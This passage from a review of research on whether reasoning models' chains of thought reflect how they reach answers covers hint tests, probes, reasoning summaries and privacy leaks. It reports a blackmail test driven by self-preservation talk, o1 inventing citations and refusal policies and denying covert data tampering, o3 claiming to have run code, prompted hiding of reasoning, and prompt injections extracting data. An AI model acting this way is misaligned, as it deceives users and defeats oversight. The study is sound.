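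| Source of the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A professor's opinion is the most acknowledged hint according to the keyword search, but the second least acknowledged according to Claude, the judge. The keyword search mostly measures whether a chain discloses the hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the chain depends on the hint to reach its answer. If a chain notes the professor's view, works through the question, and arrives at the professor's answer, the keyword search counts it as acknowledging the hint, but Claude could reasonably decide that it doesn't.

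The models' relative rankings are only partly stable across the two methods, although Young claims that they are stable. Seed-1.6-Flash comes last in both and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is first or second, but Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth. A company choosing a model by how openly it reasons would therefore make a different choice depending on the judge.

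Judging by Claude's scores, models also seem more open about breaking rules than about deferring to someone. Young speculates that safety training encourages them to flag misconduct, whereas admitting deference conflicts with training to reason independently, but the experiment doesn't test either idea. In a 2025 study that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers found a similar split on 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and under 2% of helpful ones. Ordinary users often give a model their own opinion but rarely a stolen answer key, so the lower scores for deference may be closer to their situation.

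### Hints that disappear from the answer

Most users of closed models never see the chain, so it matters whether the final answer also mentions an influence that appears there. Young searched chains and answers separately for keywords for the hint. On average across the 12 models, about 87.5% of chains contained one, compared with about 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. DeepSeek-R1 had a much smaller gap, with 95.5% and 72.5%.

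If an operator followed OpenAI's advice to hide GPT-OSS's raw chain and showed only the answers, readers would have had no sign that a hint was involved. Young calls this systematic suppression and compares it to models that behave differently when they are watched. A more ordinary explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one of four options and didn't ask what had influenced the choice, so a letter and a short justification would be unlikely to mention the hint. Keywords are also a crude measure, since a chain that dismisses the professor's opinion still contains the word "professor". The count shows how little a brief answer can reveal about the chain before it, but it doesn't establish that the models were concealing anything.

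### What silence about a hint proves

Many researchers treat the chain as an explanation of the model's decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues challenge this assumption and estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought make it, including 16 of 42 medical papers. Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that critics rely too heavily on hint tests. A chain must leave things out because it compresses a huge computation into a few sentences. Suppose a hint leads the model to examine option D more closely, and it finds a good argument there that decides its answer. A chain that includes the argument but not the hint is incomplete, but what it includes is accurate.

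Zaman and Srivastava tried several other tests on chains that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the chain had influenced it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for up to 72% in one setting with a larger model. But in the settings near 20%, about four in five answers stayed the same without the chain, which fits the critics' view better.

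Zaman and Srivastava also drew many chains per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. For Google's small Gemma model and the professor hint, this probability rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 chains. They take the rise as a sign that the model reasons about the hint even when a single chain omits it. But the probability rises with k unless the model never mentions the hint. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A user normally gets one chain, which in that example would omit the hint 87% of the time.

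The model that judged these chains was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real according to human labels, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on chains containing no hint words and reached the same conclusions. That check doesn't resolve the problem for the result with 16 chains, where each added chain gives the judge another chance to report a false mention.

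Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes from a hint to an answer. The blogger nostalgebraist explains in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that Turpin and colleagues' early bias tests had already refuted the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the chain. Mediation analysis measures how much influence takes each route:

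direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, old chain) − P(hinted answer | no hint, old chain)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, new chain) − P(hinted answer | no hint, old chain)

The old chain is the one the model wrote without the hint, and the new chain is the one it wrote with the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% with the old chain and no hint. If adding the hint while keeping the old chain raises this to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If using the new chain without the hint raises it from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three of their small models on all three sets of questions, even where the chain never mentioned the professor. When the hint was an answer in the metadata, the direct effect was usually larger than the indirect one.

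In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced the indirect route sentence by sentence. They took 40 questions on which a professor's opinion swayed a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and for each they chose a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a run with no hint, then its first two sentences, and so on, and let the model finish 100 times from each point. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as they copied more sentences, and no single sentence was responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint, which suggests it was less likely to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning.

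Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that a chain can help to cause an answer without mentioning the hint. But a reader looking for the hint in such a chain sees plausible steps, each tilted slightly towards the professor's answer, and cannot tell that the same model would have given a different answer without the professor's suggestion.

### Tasks that need the chain

METR's experiment applies the idea that the chain serves as working memory to hints. A model that must work out a hint needs the chain to do it, so the working should appear there in some form. The three hints that METR copied from Anthropic didn't require this, because the models could read off the answer at least 99% of the time without any reasoning.

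To get harder cases, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One hides the answer 4,056 in a note about a software change, as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model has to count 54 characters and add. METR paired the clues with mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the model had failed all ten times it tried, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. It then examined 21,272 chains in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. Only three plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue.

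This result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. METR accepted a chain if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In one of METR's made-up examples, the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23, as the clue "7 + 8 * 2" requires. The chain passes, although its account of where the calculation came from is false. When METR required the chain to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. A user who wants to know the source of the answer needs this stricter definition. The generous one may be enough for an auditor, because an unexplained calculation is suspicious in itself, and a second model that read the chains could nearly always tell when a clue was in use.

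The setting was also artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often ignored the clues and tried to solve the original problem, so METR used an unusual prompt that pushed it to use them. METR acknowledges that such a prompt may also make the model mention clues more often.

METR's argument is persuasive for misbehaviour that takes planning, such as sabotaging code without being noticed. It gives no assurance about simple influences, and METR says that a chain may show nothing when a model flatters a user or takes a job applicant's race into account. To study this kind of hiring decision, Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B résumés for an IT job under names that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and generated 500 chains for each version. Some kinds of sentence, such as a remark that the candidate's earlier job had been more senior, regularly pushed the decision towards rejection. Their frequency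 varied with the name, although such chains almost never mention race or gender. The bias showed up only in a comparison of many chains, so an applicant who obtained just one would read that they were overqualified and might well believe it.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Researchers use hint tests to look for one planted cause. They can also test whether the chain as a whole affects the answer, by altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic, before reasoning models existed. They cut its chains short, inserted mistakes, replaced the text with dots, and reworded it.

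In one question from their tests, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and got the correct answer, 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the chain and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it was clearly using what was written in the chain.

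Cutting the chain short changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model scored 96% on the easiest of these sets with or without a chain, so it had little need of one. Replacing the chain with dots never improved accuracy over having no chain, which suggests that the chain's content helped, not just the extra computation. Larger models relied less on their chains on most tasks, probably because they could do more of the reasoning without them.

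If a model gives the same answer after its chain is cut short, it could have reached that answer without the rest of the chain, but it may still have used the rest when it was there. A model can also depend on every line it writes and still leave out something else that affected its answer. The chains in these tests were only about four sentences long, a small fraction of what a reasoning model now writes on a hard problem.

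The method can also miss the effect of an early sentence in a long chain. Suppose a model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four bits for each of the five digits and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model then writes that it should check this another way, and ten sentences later it reaches 19. If a researcher stops the chain just after the decision to check, the model still answers 20, so that sentence appears to have had no effect. The later arithmetic gets all the credit, although the model would not have done it without first deciding to check.

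*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) let the model finish its chain instead of forcing an early answer. For each sentence, the researchers ran the chain 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They measured the sentence's importance by how much the distribution of final answers differed between runs that kept it and runs in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning in its place. The important sentences were mostly those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work, whereas calculations looked most important when the researchers forced early answers. The main experiment covered only 20 chains from one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten mathematics problems chosen because the model sometimes got them wrong, so the pattern may not hold for easier questions or other models.

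Macar and colleagues applied the approach to a well-known blackmail test in which a model acts as an assistant in a fictional company. The model discovers that an employee named Kyle is having an affair, and in some runs it threatens to expose him. Its chain may include a line such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which looks like a statement of motive. Because the model may repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later, they kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the chain. In four reasoning models, the idea was easy to remove, and its absence barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the threat had a larger effect.

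A chain can therefore include reasons that made little difference and omit reasons that mattered. Macar and colleagues suggest that self-preservation does not drive the blackmail, but their experiment does not establish this. They removed sentences about survival from the chain, but the prompt still contained the threat to the model, which could have influenced it without being mentioned in the chain. An investigator could not rely on a sentence about survival to prove the motive, or on the experiment to rule it out.

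The same work casts doubt on tests that insert handwritten text. When Macar and colleagues added their own sentences expressing, for example, ethical doubts, the blackmail rate hardly changed. When they instead used similar sentences that the model had generated at that point, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence stopped the blackmail altogether. Models often ignore text that doesn't fit what they were writing, so researchers who edit a chain by hand and see no change may wrongly conclude that the chain is irrelevant.

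### Answers settled before the chain

If a model has chosen its answer before it writes a word, the chain can at most confirm or justify it. Researchers look for such early choices with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, 2026) trained probes on five small models at the last token before the chain. They used yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most scores were above 0.9, but those on logical deduction, the task where the chains helped most, were between 0.69 and 0.88.

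A probe that predicts an answer doesn't prove that the model has settled on it, because the activations may just contain features of the question that make one answer likely. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found. The models often changed their answers, and their chains changed to match. In one case, a model that had reasoned correctly about Lionel Messi wrote instead that he is a basketball player, which made an implausible sentence about him seem plausible. In other cases, the model stated true facts in its chain and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

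These five models were not reasoning models, and when Cox and colleagues tried one that was, the probes had some success but pushing the activations rarely changed an answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a software tool. Their probes predicted the decision with scores above 0.9 before the chain began. Pushing the activations reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions at the strongest settings, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A push in an unrelated direction reversed none. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. The model normally explains in its chain that it can't play music, but under the push it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100.

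Both teams kept intervening on the model while it wrote the chain, and Cox and colleagues also did so while it gave its answer. The experiments therefore show that an intervention from outside the text can produce both a decision and a fluent justification for it, but not that the decision was final before the chain began. The chain may still affect the decision, because Esakkiraja and colleagues' probe readings before the chain agreed with those at its end only a little over 80% of the time.

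Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in the chain, they compared how well a probe could predict the final answer with how well a second model could predict it from the text so far. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe was right much earlier than the second model. On the harder GPQA questions, R1's probe and the second model improved together. The average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 for R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS the contrast was weaker, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions also lagged behind an answer it had already formed.

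When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence from the start. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe favoured one answer until the model identified that the question specified a newer version of the language. The probe's prediction and the reasoning in the chain then changed at the same time.

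Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative, though a model that is 90% sure can still gain from checking. When they stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy, so the remaining text was mostly but not entirely redundant. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals also carried some information, since they were about half as common per step in chains where the probe was confident throughout. However, their timing did not consistently match changes in the probe's confidence, so a reader can't assume that a "Wait" marks the point where the model's answer changed.

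A long chain is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer to an easy question, but it is better evidence for harder questions, at least with R1. This pattern agrees with Lanham and colleagues' older results and with METR's argument about tasks that need the chain.

### Chains that are hard to read

A chain might also determine the answer in a way that readers can't follow. R1-Zero's mixing of languages was a mild case. According to Young, Roger and Greenblatt showed in 2023 that language models can encode reasoning in text that human readers can't interpret.

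Paraphrasing can test for such a code. If the exact phrasing carries hidden information, a paraphrase with the same meaning should destroy it and make the answers worse. Lanham and colleagues had a model paraphrase the chains and found that accuracy stayed about the same, so their 2023 assistant did not seem to rely on a code. The test works only on a chain that makes enough sense to paraphrase. If a passage is gibberish, a researcher can cut it out and see whether the answer changes. A change would show that the passage mattered, but not what it meant.

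With the security company Gray Swan, METR recruited people to write prompts that would keep a model using the clues while hiding the reasoning in its chain. A team of experts spent 119 hours on this. One prompt told the model to think like a caveman who feels answers from trees and stars. The model claimed to stop counting stars at 92, but it had just written out the calculation that gives 92 as the last two digits of 56,892. The prompts often produced chains that showed neither the clue nor the steps when the clues were easy, but the steps remained visible when the clues were hard. Prompting is a weak way to test for this ability because developers don't usually train models to follow instructions about how they write their chains. METR expects that reinforcement learning could teach a model to hide more.

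## Comparisons of the chain, the summary and the final answer

Hint tests and edited chains require a researcher to interfere with the model, but a researcher who has both the chain and the answer can also compare them. OpenAI's system card for o1 includes a case where the two conflict. After a long conversation about detectors, a user asked o1 to cite papers on the problem. In its chain, o1 wrote that any references would be imaginary, that policy forbade inventing them, and that it would tell the user it couldn't find any. Its answer instead listed four papers, the first with authors, a journal and page numbers. OpenAI did a quick search for that paper and couldn't find it, but nothing in the reference itself would have warned the user.

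To find such cases, OpenAI had GPT-4o read about 100,000 of o1-preview's chains and answers to synthetic prompts. GPT-4o flagged 43 cases (0.04%) in which the model seemed to know that it was making something up. In another 91 (0.09%), the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. These counts leave out any invention that the model didn't reveal in its chain. In an example from o1, a user wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model decided in its chain that writing one would amount to cheating, but its answer was a one-line refusal that didn't give this reason, so the user couldn't dispute it. Young's hint tests showed a similar gap between chains and answers, since chains mentioned the hint far more often.

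### What summaries keep and lose

ChatGPT users saw summaries of o1's chains, and OpenAI published two checks on these summaries. It ran both on o1-preview, which used the same summarizer. In one, OpenAI used its standard prompts for testing refusals and found that 0.06% of completions had a summary with disallowed content that was absent from the answer. In the other, it looked for summaries that improperly reproduced training data and found none.

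Both checks test only whether the summarizer adds harm, not how well a summary preserves the chain. A summary of the chain about detectors could have left out every remark about imaginary references and still passed. OpenAI had also trained the summarizer to avoid disallowed content, so some omissions are deliberate.

Few independent tests of summaries exist, because outsiders need the raw chain for comparison and the companies don't provide it. Sometimes outsiders don't get a summary either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Under the three prompt settings, the summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although the models had used between 1,700 and 3,500 reasoning tokens on average. The researchers scored only the final answers because they considered the summaries too unreliable to evaluate.

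*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), an outside security paper, recovered chains that the companies keep hidden. It compared 18 chains from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol with their official summaries. All the chains came from problems in the 2025 AIME, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek also used. In 9 of the 18 Opus chains, the model stated the answer before deriving it, probably because the problems had been public for some time. The summaries of eight of these chains also gave the answer first, so readers could have noticed that the model seemed to know it already.

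In the ninth case, the summary differed from the chain in a single phrase. Opus opened its chain with the answer, 293, and wrote "Let me verify by computing." The summary also opened with 293, but continued with "Let me set up coordinates." The same calculation followed in both. Someone who read only the summary could think that the calculation produced the answer, when the model was checking an answer it already had.

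Another summary left out uncertainty that was in the chain. The problem asked for an area in the form a√b, and then for a + b. Opus began with the answer 510 and tried to recall the area that produced it, suggesting a figure based on 225 followed by a question mark. It then dropped this guess and worked out the corners of the region, which gave an area of 507√3 and therefore the answer 510. The summary states the 225 figure as fact and gives the correct area two sentences later, so a reader would see two conflicting areas with no sign that one was a guess.

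The summary that left out the most of its chain came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The problem was to find the probability of a particular arrangement of letters. In the chain, the model counted 1,920 favourable arrangements out of 10,395, reduced the fraction to 128/693, and ended with a few notes on how to present the answer. The summary covers only those notes. It is a cheerful paragraph about clear steps, with no mathematics, and would be useless to someone checking the count.

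These examples show that such losses happen, but 33 chains from one competition aren't enough to establish how common they are. The paper suggests that the losses occur because a cheaper, weaker model summarizes the work of a stronger one. Length also matters, since the paper found that the hidden chains from Claude models were about five times as long as their summaries.

Researchers can run a cleaner test on open-weight models. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) describes one that Algaba and colleagues ran on five Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models. They measured how well different texts, including the full chain and the summary, helped an evaluator tell right answers from wrong ones. The summary was nearly as useful as the full chain when the evaluator couldn't see the original question, but it added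 little when the evaluator could. The summary probably helped mostly by revealing the question and how hard it looked. Users already know their own question, so they are in the same position as the evaluator that could see it.

Models also tend to drop doubts when they summarize other kinds of text. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), 62.5% of model-written summaries of ambiguous dialogues presented an unresolved point as certain. Dialogues differ from chains of thought, so this figure isn't an error rate for reasoning summaries, but the fault is the same as in the example with the two areas.

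### Private and harmful content in the chain

A chain can also contain material that the model rightly keeps out of its answer. Suppose an assistant with access to a user's medical records is booking a restaurant table. To decide what the restaurant needs to know, it may write in its chain that the user has diabetes and HIV, and that it should mention only the diet. The chain then contains both diagnoses, even though the message to the restaurant leaves them out.

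*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models used as personal agents and found that their chains frequently contained sensitive user data. Attackers could extract the data with prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the model reads. The models could also include the data in their answers by accident. When the researchers let the models reason for longer, the answers became more cautious, but the chains revealed more.

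*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extended this work to confidential records about other people. In all four model families with a thinking mode, some replies revealed protected information only in the chain. These made up 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. Turning thinking on reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked records from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies then leaked in either the answer or the chain. A tester who read only the answers would see a 13-point improvement and miss the 10-point rise in total exposure.

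The models differed widely in how often they exposed records. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked them in its answers but exposed them in the reasoning of half its replies, while Google's Gemma 4 31B exposed them in only 3%. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them, which is consistent with Green and colleagues' earlier findings. Most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a filter that searches the chain for the original wording could miss those leaks.

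The evidence is less consistent on whether reasoning makes a model reveal less private information in the text it sends. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that, in conversations with other agents, reasoning versions of Qwen leaked more private information than non-reasoning versions. However, both versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen were among the worst leakers, so reasoning was not the only cause. Models that completed more of their task also tended to leak more. An agent that has to pass on information over several turns has more opportunities to reveal too much than a model that gives one answer.

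People who publish logs of their work with a model may also reveal private information in its hidden reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* identified 704 distinct private items in real users' sessions, including names, passwords and the keys that give software access to paid services. Of these items, 64, including 11 keys, appeared only in the reasoning. Some users may have removed the items from the visible text before publishing it, or the model may have supplied them from memory. Users can't check what the encrypted reasoning contains, so it is safest to delete those blocks before sharing a log.

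Safety assessments of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 found more harmful material in the chain than in the answer. A model can describe how to do something dangerous while it considers whether to help, and then refuse. The refusal doesn't protect users who can see the chain. DeepSeek returns R1's chain as ordinary text, so a developer who displays it has to screen both the chain and the answer. A safety test that scores only answers will miss part of what those users can read.

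### Accounts of work that never happened

A user who can't see the chain may ask the model afterwards how it got its result. The reply is new text, and it may describe work the model never did. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found this in a 2025 study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model claimed to have run Python code although it had no tool to do so, and it often defended the claim when users challenged it. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

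Transluce suggested that discarded chains may be part of the cause. Suppose a user asks for a large prime number, and the system deletes the model's chain after the model answers. When the user asks how the model found the number, the model receives the earlier exchange without the chain. The accurate reply would be that it no longer has access to how it chose the number. But people who produce large primes usually use a program, so the model is likely to say that it ran one.

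This was one of several hypotheses, and the invented accounts don't prove it. A direct test would be to ask the same follow-up question twice, once with the earlier chain kept and once with it deleted. If deletion is the main cause, keeping the chain should make the accounts much more accurate.

Deleted chains don't explain every false account. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave o1 tasks in which it could secretly pursue a goal that its developers didn't share. In one, o1 had to process some data and sometimes altered it to serve its own goal. When Apollo confronted it, o1 denied the action or gave a false explanation in 99% of cases, compared with 71% for the earlier o1-preview. Apollo had told the model what it was accused of, so it wasn't merely filling a gap in its memory. However, Apollo couldn't check the model's explanations against the reasoning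 that preceded the action, because it had no access to o1's chains and relied on short summaries that it prompted the model to write.

A model may also explain its answer without mentioning a part of the chain that clearly affected that answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers chose questions to which three models nearly always gave an answer containing a particular item, then inserted text into the chain to steer the models away from that item. DeepSeek-R1 then included the item only about 26% of the time when the inserted text was extreme and about 44% when it was more plausible. The two Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time with either version. In one example, when the researchers asked a model about its answer, it gave a different reason from the inserted one.

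OpenAI has since tried to train models to give more honest accounts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to report when it has broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about this work, gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination, which means stating false information as fact:

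| | Model confessed | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| It hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| It did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations (39.2 out of 42.1), but about 22% of its confessions were false (11 out of 50.2). Such a confession therefore gives a user good reason to check an answer rather than discard it. According to the article, models also won't confess to behaviour they don't know is wrong. So a model that can't see its earlier chain might not confess to continuing with a plausible story, because it believes the story.

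### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

A user who can check the answer independently may also want to know whether the reasoning is sound. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to solve 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, but 24 of those, or about one in six, contained a reasoning error that someone checking only the answers would have missed. The models wrote these solutions for a reader, so the error rate in their raw chains could be different.

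The count of 24 is also somewhat uncertain. Physicists reviewed most of the solutions, and in a separate review, two language models checked all of them. The two reviews agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both identified a faulty step, they chose the same one only about half the time. The lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions.

Yeadon and colleagues then had eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, look for errors in the solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the correct answer raised the models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, from 0.637 to 0.796. They caught more of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, which a model can spot just by comparing the two answers, but no more of the flawed solutions with correct answers.

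In another test, with seven of the monitors, the researchers left the solutions unchanged but gave the monitors a false answer key. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true key. When the key contradicted a correct solution, they flagged it 58 points more often. In 83% of these new false alarms, they located the supposed error in the middle of the argument. The monitors therefore relied heavily on whether the conclusion matched the key, and could report errors in sound steps to support their verdict.

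An auditor who knows that the answer is right therefore can't assume that a model's approval of the displayed reasoning adds much. Testing monitors without the answer better measures how well they check reasoning, though a balanced accuracy of 0.637 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Long chains and correct answers

Most users have no answer key and must judge an answer by other signs, such as a long chain, which might suggest careful work. Ballon and colleagues, whose work Mobini and colleagues describe, compared reasoning length with accuracy for OpenAI's o3-mini on olympiad-level mathematics problems. Within an effort setting, answers that used more reasoning tokens were less likely to be correct, although the model was more accurate overall at high effort.

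The two results can both be true if harder questions lead to longer chains. Suppose a model answers 80 easy questions with 2,000 tokens each and gets 95% right, and 20 hard ones with 10,000 tokens each and gets 50% right. Its longer chains end in wrong answers more often. But if its developer had cut it off at 2,000 tokens on the hard questions, it might have got only 30% of them right. The extra reasoning helped, even though a longer chain was still a sign that the answer was more likely to be wrong.

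Extra reasoning can also make answers worse. A model sometimes reaches the right answer partway through its chain and then switches to a wrong one. On some tasks, accuracy falls as the model reasons for longer, a pattern that researchers call inverse scaling. For example, if a simple counting question includes an irrelevant statistic, a model that keeps reasoning may end up using it.

A shorter chain isn't better in itself. A developer can shorten chains with a prompt or a setting, but Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* that the model may stop sooner without reaching its answer any faster. A fair test therefore has to compare runs on the same question at matched points in the reasoning, as they did with 198 science questions.

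Length is an even poorer guide when a user compares different models. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra performed strongly even though its chains were the shortest and least repetitive of the frontier models examined. Astra often did routine calculations without writing out the steps, and it tried fewer alternative approaches. Weaker models given its chains as context could only partly use them. A short chain from Astra may therefore reflect skill, but it also leaves a reader more to work out.

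### Confident wording and correct answers

A model's stated confidence is useful to a reader if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it calls 80% certain are correct. Mobini and colleagues cite two reasons for caution. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models could estimate their own correctness only within limits that depended on the kind of data. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common training and testing methods encourage models to guess when they should admit uncertainty.

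The wording of a raw chain may be more informative than a stated percentage. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found in 2026 that chains with more uncertain wording were more often followed by wrong answers. Such wording is a reason to check the answer, although an answer can still be wrong when the chain expresses no doubt.

Mobini and colleagues looked for a similar sign in summaries. They gave GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 scientific papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each paper, once at low effort and once at high effort. A program then searched bibliographic databases for every reference and counted it as verified if the title and authors closely matched a real record, so an unverified reference was not necessarily invented.

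At high effort, the share of verified references rose from 78.3% to 84.8%, and the median summary grew from 74 to 248 words. Two models also scored the summaries as more cautious and as mentioning more checks. These increases do not show that more checking produced better references. When Mobini and colleagues compared papers within the same effort setting, those whose summaries expressed more caution or checking did not consistently have a higher share of verified references.

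GPT-5.5 had no search tool in this experiment, so it couldn't look up its references. If a summary mentioned checking that a paper existed, the model could at most have relied on its memory, though readers might easily imagine a more thorough check.

The two studies used different tasks and models, so even if the wording of summaries seems less informative than that of chains, they can't show that the summarizer removed a useful signal. GPT-5.5's raw chains might have been just as uninformative. The summary scores were also crude. Each covered a list of 20 references, and the researchers gave missing summaries (about 14% at low effort and 10% at high effort) the lowest score, as if they had contained no caution.

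Mobini and colleagues also warn that some papers are harder to find references for. If GPT-5.5 was more cautious about those papers and also made more mistakes on them, the difficulty could have hidden a real benefit of caution. Someone with a single list and its summary can't separate these effects and would have to look up the references.

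## Studies of people who read the reasoning

People read a model's reasoning to understand how it reached an answer, to decide how far to trust that answer, and to catch mistakes. Displaying the reasoning can help with one of these but not the others, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

### Picking the sentence that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people understand chains of thought. They used chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school mathematics problems. To find which sentences depended on others, they deleted one sentence from a chain and had the model regenerate a later sentence, with the usual randomness switched off so that only the deletion could change the result. If its meaning changed, the original sentence depended on the deleted one.

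Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a model's chain of thought up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the one whose removal would change the target, and they could see how the target would begin without it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. A scientific background, frequent use of AI and extra time made no significant difference. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

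In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model instead started to plan what to find first. A reader might well pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but the model wrote much the same target without that sentence, presumably because it could still read the length in the problem.

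A reader who picks the sentence about 60 metres has found the fact that supports the target, which is enough to check the arithmetic. But to answer correctly, the reader has to predict what the model would have written from a slightly different text. The models also solved all these problems easily, so a deletion that changed the next sentence may have had no effect on the final answer. The score also varied by model, at 37.8% for R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3. The study shows that people are poor at guessing which parts of the text influenced the model, which they would need to know to explain its behaviour, but it doesn't establish that they misread the argument in a chain.

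Bogdan and colleagues have released a tool that could help with this. It draws a chain as a graph, with larger nodes for sentences that affected the answer more and dashed lines between sentences that affected each other. It needs the raw chain, so customers of closed models can't use it.

### Readable chains and useful chains

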